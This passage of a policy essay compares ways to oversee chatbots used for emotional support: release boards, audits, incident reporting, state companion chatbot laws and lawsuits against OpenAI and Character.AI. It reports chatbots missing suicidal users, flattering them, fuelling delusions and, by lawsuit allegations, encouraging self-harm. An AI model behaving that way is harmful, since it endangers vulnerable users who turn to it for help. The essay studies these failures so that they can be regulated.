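Even so, Common Sense Media did roughly what a release board would do, in about ten weeks and without special access to the system. A board could have run the same tests before the launch and told OpenAI to fix the alerts or stop promising them. It could also have insisted on testing the finished product, since the eating disorder alerts OpenAI announced on 18 August did not start working until 10 September.

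Approving a mode is therefore practical, but the approval protects only the people using that mode. The testers whose accounts said they were 19 never reached the teenage mode. And if a board refused to approve a mode, OpenAI could withdraw it and leave teenagers with the ordinary version. To prevent this, the law would have to require an approved mode before a company could admit teenagers at all. Common Sense Media recommends that OpenAI turn off teenagers' access until independent tests show that the protections work.

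A support mode for adults would be harder to apply, because people often don't intend to seek support when they start a conversation. Few would switch it on before asking for help with an email, so the product would have to detect when the conversation turned to a sensitive subject and switch by itself. OpenAI already does something like this. In October 2025 it said that ChatGPT was redirecting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

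A board could approve both the safer model and the software that decides when to use it. Suppose that software recognises 90% of people in danger, the safer model responds well to 95% of them, and the ordinary model responds well to 75% of the people the software misses. The share who get a good response is:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.93

The safer model would meet a 95% standard on its own, but the whole product would not. A board that tested only that model would approve the product without noticing that it fails the standard.

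### Which problems do all chatbots share?

Some of ChatGPT's failures are not specific to general-purpose models. The table separates the problems caused by having no fixed purpose from those a board would also find in a product like Larkstep.

| Problem | General-purpose model | Purpose-built chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No single use to approve | Severe, because support arises during other tasks | Mild, though users may raise problems outside its purpose |
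| No screening of users | Severe, apart from age rules | Moderate, because sign-up checks rely on honest answers |
| Unrelated benefits to weigh | Severe | Absent or small |
| Other people can alter it | Severe, especially for open models | Moderate, mainly through the supplier of the base model |
| The maker can deny a medical purpose | Severe under current law | Also severe, because it can call the product a wellness app |
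| Missed danger, flattery and decline in long conversations | Present | Also present, to differing degrees |

The last row covers most of the failures that reach the news. They also occur in models from companies other than OpenAI. According to Common Sense Media (2025), an earlier review with a Stanford laboratory found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions that affect young people. A purpose-built chatbot that runs on one of these models may have the same weaknesses unless its maker corrects them.

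Vecchione and colleagues blame commercial incentives for part of the problem, because companies gain when people keep talking. Their participants complained that chatbots ended every reply with a question and never let them have the last word. A purpose-built app with a monthly subscription has a similar incentive, though the maker of a ten-week course has less reason to keep people talking after it ends.

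A board could use the same simulated patients to test both kinds of product for these shared failures. Even if both failed at the same rate, it might reasonably be stricter with Larkstep about the treatment it promises, because Larkstep's users have come for help with depression and may have given up another treatment to get it. The board might also be stricter with ChatGPT about emergencies, since its users include people whom Larkstep would have turned away at sign-up.

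## What other oversight could cover general-purpose models?

A release board has trouble with ChatGPT largely because it must decide before anyone knows what people will use the model for. Four other kinds of oversight don't need a complete description of the product in advance, because they can start from a test result, an injury or the way people use the product. They differ in how quickly they find harm and whether they can stop it.

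| | Independent audit | Incident reporting | Companion chatbot law | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A launch, an update or a set date | A death, an injury or a failed safeguard | Features or use that resemble companionship | An injury, or a state's claim that a company misled people |
| Who decides? | An auditor reports; a regulator or the company acts | The company reports; a regulator acts | An attorney general and the courts | A judge or jury, unless the parties settle |
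| Can it stop a product? | Not by itself | Not by itself | A court can order changes | A court can order changes |
| How soon does it detect harm? | Before release, if the tests cover it | Days to months afterwards | When a user, parent or official complains | Usually months or years afterwards |
| Does it survive updates? | Only if auditors repeat the tests | Yes | Yes | Partly, because the evidence concerns an old version |

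### Audits with access to the model

An auditor using an ordinary account can find serious faults, as Common Sense Media did when it tested ChatGPT's parental alerts. With access to OpenAI's version records, it could also have checked whether the new teenage mode or a change of model caused the other differences.

A company might give an auditor an unreleased version of its chatbot, the threshold at which its software treats a message as dangerous, or a log of what the software did each time. In *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, Agnew, Moore and colleagues want developers to give outside auditors access to their models. In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, Serena Oduro (2026) of the research institute Data & Society asks for records of each risk a chatbot detected and how it responded, and for funding for outside evaluations.

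OpenAI reported in September 2025 that, through this kind of cooperation, testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Emotional support would be harder to audit than security, because clinicians often disagree about the best reply to someone in distress, while engineers can agree that a flaw exists and when they have fixed it. OpenAI also cooperated voluntarily, but a company could ignore an unfavorable audit of its crisis responses unless a regulator had the power to act on it.

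### Reporting incidents and failed safeguards

Under compulsory reporting, a company must tell a regulator when something goes badly wrong. The EU's AI Act already requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which can include a death or serious harm to someone's health, to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission could not enforce this requirement until August 2026, so driverless cars give a better idea of how compulsory reporting works.

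American companies must report certain crashes of driverless cars to the federal road safety agency. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the agency left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits within about three weeks, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. In 2024, it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports.

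Cruise's omission came to light because there was video of the crash. A chatbot company may hold the only full transcript of a conversation, and it may never learn that the user later died. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), suggests that the state's mental health department collect data from local mental health services on crises associated with digital products. Some cases would then come to light even if no company reported them.

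Regulators also need to know how often safeguards fail without leading to a death. JCOTS wants companies to report how many crisis referrals their chatbots make and how often they respond badly. Oduro would add false alarms, missed cases and the time it takes to hand a user over to a human.

Missed cases are the most important of these numbers and the hardest to count. At a billion weekly users, the imagined software that detects 90% of people who show signs of suicidal planning would still miss about 150,000 of them each week. They would be hidden among about 989 million users it did not flag:

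989,000,000 / 150,000 ≈ 6,600

Reviewers who read one randomly chosen conversation per person would find one missed case in every 6,600 conversations, so they would need to read about 660,000 to find 100.

A second, more sensitive filter would make this practical. If it picked out the most worrying 1% of the unflagged conversations, and these contained 80% of the missed cases, reviewers would find one missed case in about every 82 conversations they read, or 100 in roughly 8,200. The reported failure rate would still be too low, because it would leave out people whom both filters missed.

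### Duties that depend on use

New York and California passed the first companion chatbot laws in 2025. Unlike the state laws on AI therapy, they apply to products that provide companionship, whether or not anyone calls the product a therapist.

New York's law covers a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The chatbot's operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek a court order and penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

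California's law, SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Companies must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also prevent sexually explicit content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. People who suffer an injury because a company broke the law can sue. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

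These duties suit general-purpose models in one important way. They apply to the company's service, so they continue when the company replaces the model. But they cover only products that meet the definition. JCOTS notes that SB 243 gained exemptions, including for video games and smart speakers, at the request of industry representatives, and that many advocacy groups then withdrew their support. It warns that the language could exempt mainstream chatbot providers. It also criticises vague terms such as "reasonable efforts", which no technical agency has the job of clarifying.

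The laws' main effect so far is that other states have copied them. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot legislation, and several had modelled their proposals on California's. There is much less evidence that the laws have made chatbots safer. In Common Sense Media's tests, more than six months after SB 243 took effect, ChatGPT still named no hotline in most of its replies to prompts that called for a crisis resource. This suggests that having a protocol does not guarantee a good response. It does not prove that OpenAI broke the law, since many of those prompts did not mention suicide and a referral to a doctor might have been enough.

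### Lawsuits over deaths and injuries

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, pay compensation and change its product, and it doesn't require a new agency or a definition of a companion chatbot. But most of what the public has heard about the lawsuits against chatbot companies is allegation, and no reported verdict has decided whether ChatGPT or Character.AI caused a death.

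| Cases | What the claimants allege | What courts have decided | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private suits against OpenAI in California | ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged or assisted suicide | One judge should handle the cases together | 33 coordinated suits, with no reported verdict |
| Eight states against OpenAI | OpenAI misled users about safety and created a public nuisance | No reported ruling | Filed on 14 October |
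| Families against Character.AI | Its chatbots contributed to teenagers' deaths and injuries | In the leading case, most claims could proceed | Settlement reported in January |
| Kentucky against Character.AI | Its chatbots preyed on children and led them to harm themselves | No reported finding on the allegations | The company is in bankruptcy |

The best-known case against OpenAI is *Raine*, which the parents of a 16-year-old boy filed after his suicide. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a court coordinated twelve cases in February. The request for coordination discussed eight of them, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership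 team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August.

The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits and a central dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, which requires them to prove that a defect caused the harm but not that OpenAI was careless. They argue that OpenAI's design put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and that strict liability therefore does not apply.

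The eight states' case rests mainly on OpenAI's public statements. The states accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida brought a similar suit in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims in parallel and could reach different answers.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia brought the leading case against Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself because of his intimate conversations with its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, without deciding whether they were true, and treated the app as a product for her claims about its design. In January 2026 the parties to a similar case in Texas told the court they had reached a settlement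 likely to resolve the related cases, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026).

The lawsuits probably helped to change the product. In October 2025 Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* links the announcement to the growing number of suits. The change took effect about 13 months after Garcia sued, and teenagers who used the app until then had no such protection. The settlement also meant that no trial would establish whether the old design had caused the deaths.

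Kentucky brought the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot on 8 January 2026. In newly unredacted parts of the lawsuit, the state alleges that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged users to starve and injure themselves in 2025. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce this behaviour, but Character.AI had added safeguards since then, so this is weak evidence against the allegations. Auditors could have provided better evidence by testing the app in 2025.

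Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and is trying to sell its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Bankruptcy usually pauses private lawsuits, and people with claims against the company may receive only part of what it owes them. The threat of a lawsuit therefore deters OpenAI more than it deters a small company that may not survive.

Courts can sometimes act quickly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fuelled his delusions. Within about a week, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order protected her from one user but did not address how ChatGPT responds to other people's delusions.

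### Where the recommendations differ

Agnew and colleagues, Oduro, JCOTS and John Whyte all make detailed proposals. Whyte is chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors. His *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can't wait* calls for "ongoing oversight, not one-time approval". All four want chatbots to direct people in crisis to human help, and none proposes a board that must approve every general-purpose model.

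| | Agnew and colleagues | Data & Society (Oduro) | AMA (Whyte) | Virginia (JCOTS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different rules for therapy products? | Yes, with a separate category | Strict limits on therapeutic claims; design rules for all chatbots | FDA review if a tool diagnoses or treats | No, one definition for all AI chatbots |
| Who checks? | Trusted outside evaluators | Independent auditors and state attorneys general | The FDA for medical tools; developers monitor and report | Companies file risk assessments with the state; the attorney general investigates |
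| What should a chatbot say about itself? | That it is not sentient | Its limits, its risks and the signs of dependence | That it is a machine | That it is not human, throughout the conversation |
| Can it act as a friend or partner? | No | It may not simulate human presence or encourage dependence | It should reduce emotional dependence | Romantic features are off by default, but account holders can turn them on |

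Agnew and colleagues propose separate categories, which conflicts with JCOTS's single definition, but both can be partly right. A company that promises to treat depression should have to prove that its product works, but it should have to handle a suicidal user safely whether or not it makes that promise. A separate category is dangerous only if it exempts general-purpose models from the safety duties.

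The disagreement about notices comes partly from studying different people. Oduro reports that Data & Society's interviewees knew they were talking to software, so telling them again would do little. Agnew and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, and most of those who developed delusions believed that their chatbot was sentient. A notice may be useless to most users and too weak for the few who most need it. Testing whether a chatbot corrects someone who calls it conscious would therefore be better than checking that it displays a notice.

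JCOTS's plan also has a practical problem. The state's mental health department would receive the risk assessments, but JCOTS acknowledges that Virginia has no oversight agency with the technical expertise to implement an AI law. It also notes that attorneys general often have few resources and many other consumer problems to deal with.

### What a committee could still do

A standing committee with the same mix of members as Larkstep's board could supply some of that expertise, though its role would not include approving ChatGPT. Several states could share the committee so that each would not have to hire its own specialists.

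The committee's most useful job would be to set test standards. Companies can't report how many crises their models miss until someone defines a missed crisis. The committee could publish example conversations with agreed judgements and explain the hard cases. It would also have to decide how many unnecessary referrals are acceptable in exchange for catching one more person in danger. Each company currently makes that decision alone, though it is partly an ethical one.

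The committee could also review serious incidents from all companies. A court hears about one person at a time, but a committee might notice that deaths at three companies all followed very long conversations. It could follow the example of American air accident investigators, who look for causes instead of assigning blame. People suing for damages cannot use the investigators' official reports as evidence. A similar rule might make chatbot companies more candid, but it should not stop families from obtaining the original transcripts.

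Ordering a company to withdraw a feature is the strongest power the committee could have, and the closest to a research ethics committee's power to suspend a study. The committee might suspend memory of past conversations, a romantic persona or a parental alert that does not work. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, so a quick withdrawal is technically possible. A suspension could last 30 days, with a hearing before any extension and a right of appeal to a court.

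Some faults are not limited to one feature. If a model flatters users in every kind of conversation, the committee would have to order the company to restore an earlier version or keep teenagers off the service. It would also have to consider users who had become attached to whatever it withdrew.

Without a committee, judges may have to write technical rules themselves. According to The Express Tribune's *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), the states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. A judge would need a lot of expert help to decide whether a company had complied with such an order.

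### Privacy, free expression, cost and self-reporting

To measure missed crises, somebody has to read private conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without consent. Stored conversations can also end up where users never expected. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia have opposed Character.AI's plan to include users' data in its bankruptcy sale.

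Oversight can rely on simulated users for most tests and on volunteers' conversations for some of the rest. To check for missed crises, reviewers could read conversations on the company's own secure systems, with names removed, without taking any data away. Removing names would not make a detailed account of someone's life anonymous, so the law should also forbid any other use of the material. Users would still lose some privacy, which is easier to justify for 8,200 conversations than for 660,000.

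American companies may also argue that a chatbot's replies are speech protected by the First Amendment. JCOTS adds that users may have a right to receive those replies. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), xAI challenged a Colorado AI law in April 2026 partly on free speech grounds, arguing that the law would force it to change how it trains Grok. That law concerned automated decisions about consumers, not emotional support, but a company could make a similar argument against a rule about what its chatbot may discuss.

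JCOTS's answer is to regulate design features instead of content. A rule that users must be able to leave a conversation easily does not forbid any opinion. A ban on sycophancy is harder to defend this way, because someone has to judge whether the chatbot agreed too much. Reporting duties can also fail in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate certain kinds of content. A duty to report how many crises a chatbot missed has a better chance of surviving, because the information is more factual.

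Reviewing 8,200 conversations at ten minutes each would take one person about 34 working weeks. A company as large as OpenAI could easily afford that every month, but a start-up could not, so the heaviest duties should apply only to companies with very large numbers of users. Fees from those companies could pay for auditors and the committee.

Most of these systems still depend on what companies choose to disclose. A company decides what counts as a crisis referral, writes its own risk assessment and may know more than anyone else about a user's death. A regulator could choose the auditors, keep some tests secret, protect employees who expose false figures and compare companies' reports with data from hospitals and crisis services. The penalty for hiding an incident should be much larger than the penalty for reporting one late. Cruise's $1.5 million penalty would be trivial for a company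 with a billion users.
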